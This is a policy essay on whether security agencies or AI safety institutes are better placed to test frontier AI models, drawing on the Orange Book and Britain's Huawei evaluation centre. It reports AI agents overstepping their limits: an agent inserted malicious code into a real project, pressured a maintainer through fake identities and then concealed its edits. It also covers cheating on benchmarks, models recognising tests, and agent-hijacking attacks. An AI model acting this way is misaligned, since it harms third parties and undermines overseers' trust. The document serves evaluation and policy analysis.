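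VandeHei and Transformer could both be largely right. VandeHei was describing an agency that could red-team top models and also handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and nobody claims that CAISI could handle such a crisis. He was also considering staff numbers as well as skill, and the NSA has far more people. Transformer was reporting a reputation, which a small team can deserve. But if VandeHei's "only" applies to red-teaming alone, it is hard to defend, because CAISI had already found a way to take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

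### What evidence would settle it?

The best evidence would come from a contest in which a developer gave both teams the same unreleased model for the same two weeks, with equal computing power and a set of tasks that neither had seen. The team that got the higher score out of the model would be better at elicitation. The developer could also train a hidden behaviour into the model and see which team found it. No results from such a contest are public.

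It would also help to know how many people on each side have fine-tuned a large language model, and how often developers have confirmed the weaknesses each side reported. CAISI hasn't published those numbers, but outsiders can read some of its work. It has studied how attackers hijack AI agents and how models cheat, assessed Kimi K3 with AISI, and published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* with AISI, the company Gray Swan and several AI developers. The NSA has published nothing comparable on frontier models, but its usual secrecy would explain that, so the gap is little evidence of a lack of skill. System cards don't reliably show how skilled either side is, because developers choose whom to credit.

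Outsiders can therefore check some of CAISI's competence but have to take the NSA's on trust. Competence also doesn't ensure that the government will act on CAISI's results. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took the model off the market in June, and the results had little influence on the decision.

### What might a good hacker not know?

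The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times story, describes AISI's red team in May 2026. Four testers wanted a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. Rephrasing the request didn't work, so they used a custom algorithm to send the chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The testers needed machine-learning skills to get the recipe, though a biologist could judge whether it would work.

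*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published in January 2025, shows how much this kind of work can change a result. Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that the model was fairly safe. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI designed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

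The red team developed its attacks on one random set of tasks and measured how well they worked on another, as machine-learning researchers habitually do. Penetration testers have less need to do this, because finding one way into a client's network is enough to show that it can be broken into.

Evaluators usually need a success rate, and an average can mislead them. In the same study, CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. The rate reached only 80% because some attacks hardly ever worked, which the 57% average had hidden.

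Evaluators also have to decide how long to let the model try. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model looks and how fast the field appears to be advancing. It has released software that keeps a test running while the results are uncertain and stops it once they settle. A mathematician at GCHQ or the NSA could learn all this, but probably not during a 30-day test.

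Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In April 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked could reliably distinguish AISI's test scenarios from real use when prompted to. That month it also described how an agent called OpenClaw, running in an isolated environment, worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An intelligence agency would have more to lose than AISI if a model learned such things about it, especially if the model was running on the developer's computers.

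Malicious programs often check whether they are running on a security analyst's machine and do nothing if they are. An analyst can usually find the check in the program's code and disable it. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model that recognises when it is being tested, because that ability is spread across billions of numbers in the model.

Testers also have to read the record of each run for signs of cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes CAISI's search for cheating on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and OpenAI's o3 had in one. It found no such cases for the other models it tested. Testers could prevent this kind of cheating by cutting off internet access, but real attackers have that access, so the test might then understate what the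 model can do.

### AISI's accident in July 2026

AISI left internet access on in its cyber tests for that reason. According to its *Incident Report*, it had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In late July, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing simulated network with a new one.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff discovered that an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities it created to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same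 challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had started on 25 July. It happened in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The tenth was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

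AISI's staff specialise in testing agents, and the sandbox that seals their tests off from AISI's other systems held. Their mistake was to leave the agent's internet access unrestricted. They knew how to restrict it, because they already used finer controls in all their other evaluations. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. But the agent misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed, too.

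A traditional security team might have done better, because it would probably have blocked internet access by default and monitored the test live, as AISI does now. On one of the NSA's isolated networks, the agent couldn't have reached the open-source project, but the NSA would have learned less about what the model could do with a real attacker's tools. If the NSA did connect such a test to the internet, an accident could be more serious than AISI's, because anyone who traced the attack to the agency might take it for an American operation.

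Explaining the agent's behaviour required different skills. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the test is a simulation. A security officer who had read only the original transcripts might have concluded from the model's reasoning that it had made an honest mistake.

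AI companies have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

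The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of GCHQ, published advice on preventing such accidents in November 2026. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give it credentials that they can quickly revoke, and practise emergency shutdowns. It also advises against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. AISI (2026) had similarly concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

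Containment is mostly ordinary security practice, so the agencies' staff would probably need less retraining for it than for any other part of an evaluation. But even with the NCSC's help, AISI had to keep its highest-risk cyber tests on hold for about two months.

### Is AI red-teaming a kind of software testing?

CISA was optimistic about how much its staff already knew. In late 2024, its deputy chief AI officer, Jonathan Spring, and a colleague, Divjot Singh Bawa, argued in *AI Red Teaming* that AI red-teaming belongs within the methods engineers have used to test software for more than four decades. They accept that AI needs some new tools but see no reason for a drastically different approach.

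They give three reasons. The first is that software has always carried safety risks. In 1986, race conditions in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. These are errors in which operations happen in the wrong order, and they are often hard to reproduce. The second is that engineers already test whether software works in unexpected conditions, such as when a car brakes automatically on a slippery road. The third is that ordinary software can be unpredictable too. A flaw discovered in 2021 in NGINX, a popular web server, could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing a byte or so of the data sent to it.

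The argument works well for finding security flaws in a product that uses a model, but less well for measuring dangerous abilities. A brake engineer can test whether brakes do what they are supposed to do. An evaluator wants to know the most that a model could do for someone with bad intentions, including things its developer never intended, and has no specification to test against.

Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can answer every interesting question about how every program will behave. Engineers can still prove useful things about particular programs, but a proof that a language model would never help anyone make a weapon is much harder to imagine, because nobody can define "help" precisely enough. *Agent Security RFI*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), agrees with CISA that many of the security questions are old.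 It argues that agents also raise new ones because, unlike traditional software, they don't just execute predefined instructions.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for software that recognises a test. They detected emissions tests and cut their pollution while the tests lasted. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

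CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows how the two kinds of testing fit together. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new conventional security flaws in the product. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws, but it then combined them with an agent hijacking attack that got past those protections. The full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

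OpenAI says the CAISI team that found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent had expertise in both cybersecurity and the security of AI agents. A conventional security tester might have found the flaws but dismissed them as harmless, while someone who knew only about prompts might have hijacked the agent without finding the flaws that made hijacking so damaging. The team also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

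This case partly supports CISA's view. CAISI describes hijacking as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, much as it would an ordinary bug. The method isn't explained, but fixing the two conventional flaws could have been enough to stop the full attack.

Hijacking itself is harder to fix than the flaws that make one attack dangerous. A programmer can usually keep instructions and data apart in a database, but current agents generally combine them in a single input, so attackers may still be able to hijack an agent after a company patches those flaws.

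AISI also used a mixed team of AI red-teamers and biosecurity experts when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that summer. The team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI had given the testers versions of its models without some of the safeguards and let them read its safety monitors' reasoning. Without that access, even skilled testers would have found some of the weaknesses much more slowly.

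### Who is left to do the testing?

CISA has lost many of the people Spring and Bawa were counting on. In *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (August 2026), Greig reported that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs since Trump took office. The Brennan Center reported in June that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. CISA had gone all of Trump's term so far without a Senate-confirmed director.

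CISA planned to hire about 300 people, which would replace less than a third of those it had lost. In September, about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The acting director was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, so few of the new hires are likely to test frontier models.

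Spring and Bawa had expected CISA's vulnerability management staff to do much of the agency's share of model testing. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

The NSA avoided steep cuts, but the Brennan Center describes a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025. Trump dismissed the director, General Timothy Haugh, that April. Haugh's civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, also lost her post. An acting director ran the agency until Rudd's appointment. Engineers can run tests without a permanent director, but the executive order makes the director personally responsible for the threshold, so more upheaval in the leadership could affect which models the government reviews.

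Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July 2026, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). ABC News mentioned other departures but did not say how many.

### Budgets and pay

AISI's budget is roughly six or eight times CAISI's, depending on whether a loan to CAISI is counted. In November, ABC News gave CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, counting only money from Congress. In July, Transformer reported that CAISI had about $15 million for the year and that AISI had almost six times as much. Transformer's figure for CAISI included half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which CAISI was spreading over two years. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at between $80 million and $90 million.

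The Star gives a much larger figure for AISI, £360 million (about $480 million). That must be several years' funding, since it would last more than five years at the rate the other two reports imply.

Transformer reported in July that a bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that a House committee's ceiling allowed. Another draft would have authorised $100 million, putting CAISI's funding above AISI's. The NSA's budget is classified, so its spending on testing models can't be compared with theirs.

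AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The Star. The main US federal pay scale had about the same maximum in 2025, though special schemes let some agencies pay technical specialists more. Many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who left a $2 million package for AISI's top rate would take a pay cut of about 90%.

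*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has nevertheless been good at attracting top technical people. Some of its staff described their time there to the New York Times as a "tour of duty". AISI can offer researchers access to unreleased models, influence over how companies protect those models, and the chance to publish. The NSA could offer that access and influence, but it would rarely let researchers publish and couldn't hire most foreign ones.

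The New York Times also reported that some of AISI's staff came from British intelligence agencies, though it didn't say how many. An engineer who moves from GCHQ to AISI isn't turning down a multimillion-dollar offer unless an AI company also wants to hire them. Security staff are therefore cheaper to recruit, but AI companies may well start making them offers once they have learned to evaluate frontier models.

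### The agencies' own machine-learning research

The governments also pay for machine-learning research through their security and defence bodies. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect hidden behaviours in AI models. The organisers trained some models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and research teams had to work out which ones. NIST helped to run the tests. The work was good practice for catching a model that behaves well only during an evaluation. But the organisers could check every answer because they knew which models they had tampered with, and nobody can do that with a new frontier model.

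DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on defending AI systems from deception through its GARD programme. In 2025, it began SABER, a programme to develop red teams for AI that the armed forces use on the battlefield. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, teams built systems that found and fixed flaws in open-source software. The organisers had to plant realistic flaws and score the systems automatically, much as the designers of a hacking test do.

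Universities and companies did most of this work, while the agencies' own staff mainly chose and supervised the projects. DARPA's programme managers usually leave after a few years and take their experience with them. Neither IARPA nor DARPA is part of the NSA, so an NSA evaluator may know their results without having the skills of the people who produced them. The NSA's own research is mostly secret. Some of the agency's staff will have learned to train models from its decades of work on pattern recognition, but they probably won't have learned from it how to get the most out of a chatbot that another organisation has built.

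In Britain, GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and AISI are partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with universities and the Alan Turing Institute. The laboratory studies how attackers could exploit AI systems and how AI could change cyberattacks, so its staff will probably learn about both security and machine learning.

Dstl also has an Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which trains AI agents to protect simulated networks. The agents are usually much smaller than frontier models, and they defend instead of attacking, but the researchers still have to build a realistic network, decide what counts as success and measure it over many runs. This is probably the closest of these programmes to AISI's work on cyber ranges, and someone who had worked on it could help to build a range without much retraining.

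## What do earlier and other arrangements show?

Security agencies evaluated commercial technology long before anyone asked them to test AI models. In the 1980s the NSA began rating computer systems that the Pentagon might buy, and from 2010 GCHQ supervised a laboratory that examined network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company. Both programmes ran for years and left a public record, so outsiders can see what went wrong.

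### The Orange Book

In the 1970s, the American armed forces wanted computers that people with different clearances could share without secret files reaching users who weren't cleared to see them. The Pentagon first paid contractors to build them. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the plan late in the decade so that commercial manufacturers would build the systems and the government would evaluate them.

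Walker considered putting the evaluators in the Commerce Department's standards bureau, now NIST. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, objected fiercely when they met in 1980, and the Computer Security Center opened inside the NSA in 1981. (It later became the National Computer Security Center, which is unrelated to Britain's NCSC.) Commerce and the intelligence agencies had a very similar argument about AI in May 2026.

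The Center published its criteria in 1983, in a book with an orange cover. The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. For a C2 rating, a system had to identify each user, let users control who could open their files, and keep a record of security events. At B1 and above, it also had to label files by classification and stop programs from copying secret information to places where people with lower clearances could read it. A1 also required mathematical proofs about the design.

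The Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1996) describes how the NSA rated products. A manufacturer submitted a proposal, and the NSA considered whether defence and intelligence agencies were likely to buy the product. If they were, NSA staff checked that the design and documents were complete. About five evaluators then spent seven to ten days, usually at the manufacturer's offices, deciding whether the product was ready. If it was, it waited for a team to become available.

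The evaluation proper began with the manufacturer training the team on the product. The team analysed the design, then ran the manufacturer's tests and some of its own. Senior evaluators reviewed the work before the NSA added the product to a public list. The NSA also published a report on each product, sometimes long afterwards. It charged no fee, but manufacturers spent a good deal on documents, travel and staff time.

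A C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year after the readiness check. The NSA advised manufacturers to schedule that check about eight months before launch, so even an evaluation that ran on schedule would produce a rating about four months after launch. Higher ratings took longer. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

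The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticised the process as "very time consuming" and warned that it delayed products. The ratings also no longer matched how people used computers. By then, the Center had not rated any computer with networking software in the evaluated version, and adding that software to some of the rated computers would formally void their ratings.

Manufacturers and evaluators often disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft had named RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. According to Lipner, people at the time thought this was because RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers believed such a check would slow the system too much. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange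 Book asked for very little at those levels. The evaluators argued that they couldn't understand the products without such documents. Manufacturers paid people to write them, but their own engineers didn't use them.

The Center completed only 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990, including repeat evaluations of new versions. To create demand, the government issued a policy in 1987, known as "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The Center completed 17 evaluations in 1994, its busiest year, and had completed 76 in total by 1998. Few manufacturers attempted the highest ratings, because few customers wanted to buy products that had them.

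Lipner concludes that the programme probably did more harm than good. It encouraged manufacturers to add basic security features, though they might have done so anyway, but it diverted researchers and engineers into features that customers never used. When independent researchers began exposing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Lipner had managed a project at Digital Equipment, a manufacturer, that aimed for an A1 rating, and he cancelled it in 1990 because the market was too small. His complaints about unreasonable evaluators may therefore be one-sided, but the failure of evaluated products to withstand attack better than others is a much more serious criticism.

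### Why did commercial laboratories take over?

The NSA didn't have enough evaluators for every product, and the law barred it from directly evaluating products that weren't intended to protect classified information. It also accepted products only from American manufacturers. European countries set up their own scheme, so a company that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe had to have its product evaluated twice.

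By 1996, the NSA and NIST were planning to license commercial laboratories to evaluate products for the lower ratings. At the end of the decade, an international standard called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. Countries that joined the Common Criteria's recognition arrangement accepted each other's certificates for the lower levels of evaluation, so manufacturers did not have to repeat those evaluations in another member country.

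Under the American scheme described in GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a manufacturer chose one of ten accredited laboratories, negotiated a price and paid for the evaluation. A validation body managed by the NSA checked the laboratory's work and issued the certificate. From July 2002, government policy required new purchases for national security systems to be evaluated products, with some exceptions.

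Officials told the GAO that nearly every evaluated product had software flaws, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But a manufacturer could remove a flawed feature from the scope of the evaluation instead of fixing it. The feature could then stay in the product, and a customer who looked only at the certificate might not realise that nobody had approved it.

Evaluation remained slow even with more laboratories. Manufacturers needed about six months to prepare their documents before testing could start. Ten of the 18 agencies that told the GAO about buying evaluated products complained that the versions on the list were not the latest. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reported a Cisco executive's warning that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved.

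The staff shortage had partly moved from the evaluators to the validators who checked their work. The scheme lost about ten validators in the 2005 fiscal year, and new ones took one to two years to train. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation grew from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

The GAO also found that nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. The laboratories knew how many flaws they had found and how many the manufacturers had fixed, but nondisclosure agreements made it hard for officials to collect the figures. In 2014, the officials running the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and they limited the scheme to narrow tests of specified features.

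The scheme still operates in this form. Agencies protect classified data with products from the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, and these products still go through Common Criteria evaluation. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* requires each laboratory to complete a commercial evaluation every year under the scheme's supervision, and the laboratory receives points for any problems the supervisors identify.

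### Would a rating scheme suit AI models?

The Orange Book programme was much more open than the NSA's current testing of AI. Manufacturers could read the criteria, argue about them with evaluators in an online forum and comment on proposed interpretations. Customers could look up a product's rating and the reasons for it. The NSA allowed all this while working on systems for secret files, so its involvement alone doesn't explain why the government withheld the framework for AI testing in August 2026.

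The Orange Book measured how well a product protected information, so manufacturers wanted a high rating. If a manufacturer couldn't provide evidence for a feature, its product got a lower rating. A test of hacking ability gives an AI developer the opposite incentive, because a high score may bring a government review and a delayed launch. If the evaluators fail to bring out the model's full ability, the developer has little reason to correct them. A rating of a model's safeguards would be closer to the Orange Book, since the developer would want to prove that the safeguards were strong.

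A year-long evaluation would be too slow for frontier models. If the NSA had started one on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the evaluation would still have been under way when Mythos 5.1 appeared in September. However, much of the delay in the old programme came from reading documents and arguing about designs, while evaluators can run automated tests of a model in days.

Updates would be harder to handle. Once a product had a rating, the NSA let the manufacturer's own trained analyst study each change and present the results to a review board, which was quicker than starting again. This works for ordinary software because an analyst can list the parts that have changed. Further training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend, so evaluators would have to repeat their tests. An analyst's report might be enough for a small change to the filters around the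 model, but it would still be sensible to repeat some of the attacks.

AI has a problem much like the one with networking software. A model that can use the internet, run programs and try again after a failure is much more capable than the same model answering questions in a chat window. A government rating based on the chat window would be as misleading as a C2 rating that stopped applying once the computer was connected to a network.

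Licensed laboratories look more promising. Companies such as Irregular already test models' hacking ability, and a licensing scheme could let the government use more of them without hiring their staff. But a laboratory that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient, so the government would need its own experts to check the results. The American scheme struggled to keep such experts even for ordinary software. Few such experts could elicit a frontier model's full ability, and AI companies would want to hire those who could.

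### Britain's Huawei centre

British telephone companies used a lot of Huawei equipment, and the government wanted to manage the risk to national security. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the NCSC had the final say on its work programme and sponsored its staff's security clearances.

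The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how the centre ran in 2020. All 39 staff needed Developed Vetting, Britain's Top Secret clearance, which typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. The staff examined Huawei's products and source code, the human-readable version of its software, and could do their main work only in the centre's secure premises. Despite pandemic restrictions, they produced 30 reports that year: 24 on single products, five on the combinations of products that telephone companies had installed, and one on software quality.

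The government set up the oversight board in 2014 under GCHQ's head of cybersecurity. After the NCSC opened, its chief executive chaired the board. A senior Huawei executive was the deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The board reported to the prime minister's national security adviser and published an annual report.

It also monitored whether Huawei was interfering. Every year, security-cleared auditors from the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked that the centre could operate independently of the company's headquarters. For 2020, they noted that Huawei had delivered six of nine requested hardware items late and had been slow to renew the letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money and staff. The board concluded that neither problem had affected the centre's work. However, the audits did not cover the quality of the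 testing or whether a company-owned centre was the right model.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence in Huawei fell sharply after 2017. In that year's report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, the board still judged that the arrangements had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. By March 2019, it was reporting "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, though it did not believe the Chinese state had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). In 2020, Converge Digest reported that the board had described a flaw of "national significance" and still had no confidence that Huawei could carry out its plan to improve.

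The centre was good at finding individual flaws. In 2019, it found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-line equipment, and the company fixed them and rewrote some of the code. Huawei also fixed everything the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year. The company's engineers could fix each reported flaw and still write new code that was just as bad.

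The board could therefore give only limited assurance in 2020 that the long-term risks could be managed, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. One concern was that many products contained an old operating system that its supplier was about to stop supporting. At the start of 2021, a quarter of the affected circuit boards were still in use, and Huawei and the telephone companies had yet to deal with them.

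For years, the centre also had trouble confirming that the code it read was the code in the equipment. A manufacturer turns source code into a binary, the version a machine runs, and small differences in that process can change the binary. An evaluator who can't match the binary to the source code might approve good source code while the network runs something else. In 2020, a decade after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight software versions that met the NCSC's standard for matching binaries to source code, and promised to do the same for all the carrier products it officially released in Britain from that December.

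American policy then undermined the arrangement. US sanctions hampered the centre's work so badly that Huawei and the NCSC had to move it into a separate company. When the US tightened its export rules in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. That July, the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The board still called the staff's expertise "world-class", but the staff couldn't control what went into the equipment.

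### What would a similar centre do for AI?

A permanent centre at each AI company would solve some practical problems. Its staff could get their clearances before a new model arrived and learn the company's systems over several years. They could test models during training instead of waiting for a 30-day review near the end. If the company paid, the centre might be able to offer higher salaries than the civil service can.

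Setting up a separate centre for each developer would take a lot of people. The centre employed 39 to examine one company's products. At that size, centres for the five developers that had CAISI agreements in May 2026 would employ 195. AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff for all its work. The five centres would also compete with AISI and the companies for machine-learning specialists, which might leave each team too weak to do much.

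Company ownership of the evaluation centre would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for Huawei, because an AI evaluator might well want a job with the developer. An examiner at the Banbury centre was unlikely to be hoping for one at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. Annual audits could detect late deliveries or a budget cut, but they would be much less likely to detect an evaluator who didn't try very hard to break a model.

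Access to the company's product would help less than it did with Huawei. An expert can find a flaw by reading source code, but AI evaluators can't judge a model's hacking ability by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. They still have to run the model and find ways to draw out that ability. Having the weights would let them do this without relying on the company's servers, and train the model further so that it stops refusing requests.

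Evaluators should find it easier to check that they tested the right model. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and the evaluators could compare it with their copy. They would also need to confirm that the public service ran those weights with the filters and instructions they had tested. Otherwise, the company could run something different from what they tested, by mistake or on purpose, as the NCSC worried Huawei might with its binaries.

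Huawei's record of repairs is a reason to be cautious about treating jailbreak fixes as progress. AISI finds ways past a model's safeguards, and developers fix them. If testers find new ones just as easily in the next model, the fixes show that the developer is cooperative but not that its safeguards are getting stronger. AISI's measurements of how long each jailbreak takes to develop are a better indication of that than the number fixed.

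The centre also shows that cleared evaluators can criticise a named company in public. The board decided that its 2021 report didn't need a confidential annex, so the published version contained its full analysis. But Huawei was a foreign company that Britain's closest ally had sanctioned, and ministers had little reason to protect its reputation. They might be much less willing to publish such a report about an AI company that they hoped would build data centres in Britain.

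### France's INESIA

France announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, just before it hosted an international AI summit. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), INESIA's mission was to bring together existing organisations. France could therefore start without hiring new staff, while hiring took the British and American governments many months.

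INESIA has four members (LNE, 2025). ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, and Inria is the public research institute for computer science. PEReN is a team of data scientists that helps regulators study digital platforms. LNE, the national testing and measurement laboratory, has more than 15 years' experience of measuring AI and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations, including of language, image and robotics systems. However, testing an image classifier is very different from measuring how well a frontier model can hack.

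The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads INESIA alongside the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, according to Indiplomacy. The secretariat includes ANSSI, the French cyber agency, so ANSSI is close to INESIA's leadership. ANSSI only defends networks, while other French agencies collect intelligence, so INESIA's cyber experts don't face the NSA's temptation to keep a software flaw secret and use it for spying. The enterprise directorate has a different conflict of interest, since part of its job is to help French technology companies grow.

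INESIA's members were already working together in its first weeks. In February 2025, ANSSI presented a paper on the cyber risks to AI systems. Five French institutions, including Inria, LNE and PEReN, signed it along with 19 international partners. However, this was an ANSSI paper about protecting AI systems, not an INESIA evaluation of a model. INESIA's design has clear advantages over one led by an intelligence agency, but neither the paper nor INESIA's launch announcements provide evidence that it can test frontier models well.

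### A research laboratory instead of an evaluator

Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, where the security agencies and AISI work with universities, takes a slower approach. The government launched it with £8.22 million to study AI security, not to decide whether a company's new model is dangerous.

Its main value to evaluators may be the people it trains. A doctoral student who spends three years attacking machine-learning systems alongside GCHQ's specialists would know much more about models than most hackers and more about hacking than most AI researchers. AISI or the NCSC could then hire that student, who might already have a security clearance. This would address the shortage of suitable people more directly than moving existing intelligence officers into evaluation, but it would not help a government that has to test a model next month.

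### Could outside assessors check the NSA?

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed keeping the NSA's classified benchmark but having federally funded research centres, appointed by the Defense Department, assess it. These centres are nonprofit organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements, and their staff already have clearances and secure buildings. The Federation names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

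The centres' agreements restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. This gives them an advantage over the commercial laboratories in the Common Criteria scheme. Government officials would still decide which models the rules covered, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services, where independent assessors do the testing. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get a model early, so that a company that wasn't chosen could see why.

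The centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors every centre the Federation names. The Institute for Defense Analyses' centre is closer still, because the NSA itself sponsors it and relies on its mathematicians for help with codes. If that centre told the NSA's director that the threshold was wrong, it would be criticising its main customer. Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute would be a better choice.

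The NSA has worked with organisations like these before. MITRE staff helped to write the Orange Book, and people from federal contract research organisations served on the evaluation teams. They added technical skill, but they worked alongside the NSA's evaluators rather than acting as an outside check on them. Manufacturers still complained that the interpretations were one-sided. The Federation's assessors would need the right to report disagreements to someone other than the NSA, such as the congressional intelligence committees, or they too could fail to provide an outside check.

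The Federation accepts that an extra assessor also takes time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. That seems right for checking the benchmark and the threshold, which the assessors could do before any particular model arrived. Repeating the NSA's tests on each model within 30 days would be much harder. They could instead retest a few models and check the records of the rest for errors. The centres' previous projects in AI and cybersecurity, which the Federation cites, don't establish that their staff can elicit the full ability of a frontier model.

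The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an earlier memo by a different author, proposed enlarging CAISI instead. CAISI would have 80 to 150 technical staff and its own highly secure computers, cut off from other networks, where it could run models and ask them classified questions. The memo estimates setup costs of $155 million to $275 million and running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year. Even the lowest estimate of the running costs is more than six times CAISI's $10 million budget.

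The enlarged centre would combine machine-learning skill and access to secrets in one civilian organisation, which no existing American body clearly does. However, it would take more than 18 months to reach full strength on the memo's schedule. The outside assessors could start sooner and would cost less, but they would only correct the NSA's work and would not give the government a second organisation able to do that work.

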